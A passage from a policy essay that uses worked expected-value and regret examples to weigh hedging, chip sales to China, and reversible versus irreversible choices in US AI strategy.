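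Hedging can also leave every option underfunded. Sullivan told PBS that the United States should "lay chips on both bets", large language models and models of the physical world. That works if half the money buys more than half the benefit. But a half-built chip factory makes no chips, and a laboratory with half the compute it needs may never reach the frontier. If splitting the budget cut the mixed policy's scores from 7 and 6 to 3 and 3, its largest regret would be 7, worse than the race's 6. It also would not have the best expected score at any probability.

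The example also gives a test for whether a mixture is worth choosing. The race and adoption have the same expected score, 5, when a decisive lead is 37.5 percent likely. A mixture can be the best choice at some probability only if it scores more than 5 at 37.5 percent. Cheap measures that help in most worlds, such as securing weights and repairing software, will often pass this test, but two half-funded national projects may not.

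Finally, waiting is often worthwhile when a choice can't be reversed. Washington can approve chip sales to China next year, but it can't recall chips that Nvidia has already shipped. Suppose that selling gains 1 point if a lead in AI is fleeting and loses 5 if it is decisive, and that the chance of a decisive lead is 10 percent. Selling now gains 0.4 points on average (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5). If the government will know in a year which kind of lead it is, and waiting reduces the gain from 1 to 0.7, then waiting gains 0.63 on average (0.9 × 0.7), because the government will sell only if the lead is fleeting.

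Waiting has irreversible effects too. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* warns that controls not only encourage Chinese self-reliance but may also lead suppliers to rearrange their supply chains so that future controls can't reach them. In the example, waiting is better only if there is at least a 63 percent chance that China will still want the chips in a year. Beijing has let in so few H200s that it isn't safe to assume the chance is that high.

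Keeping every choice reversible also makes promises less credible, as foreign customers learned when they lost access to Anthropic's models in June. A safety agreement that either country can leave at a month's notice gives neither much reason to slow down.
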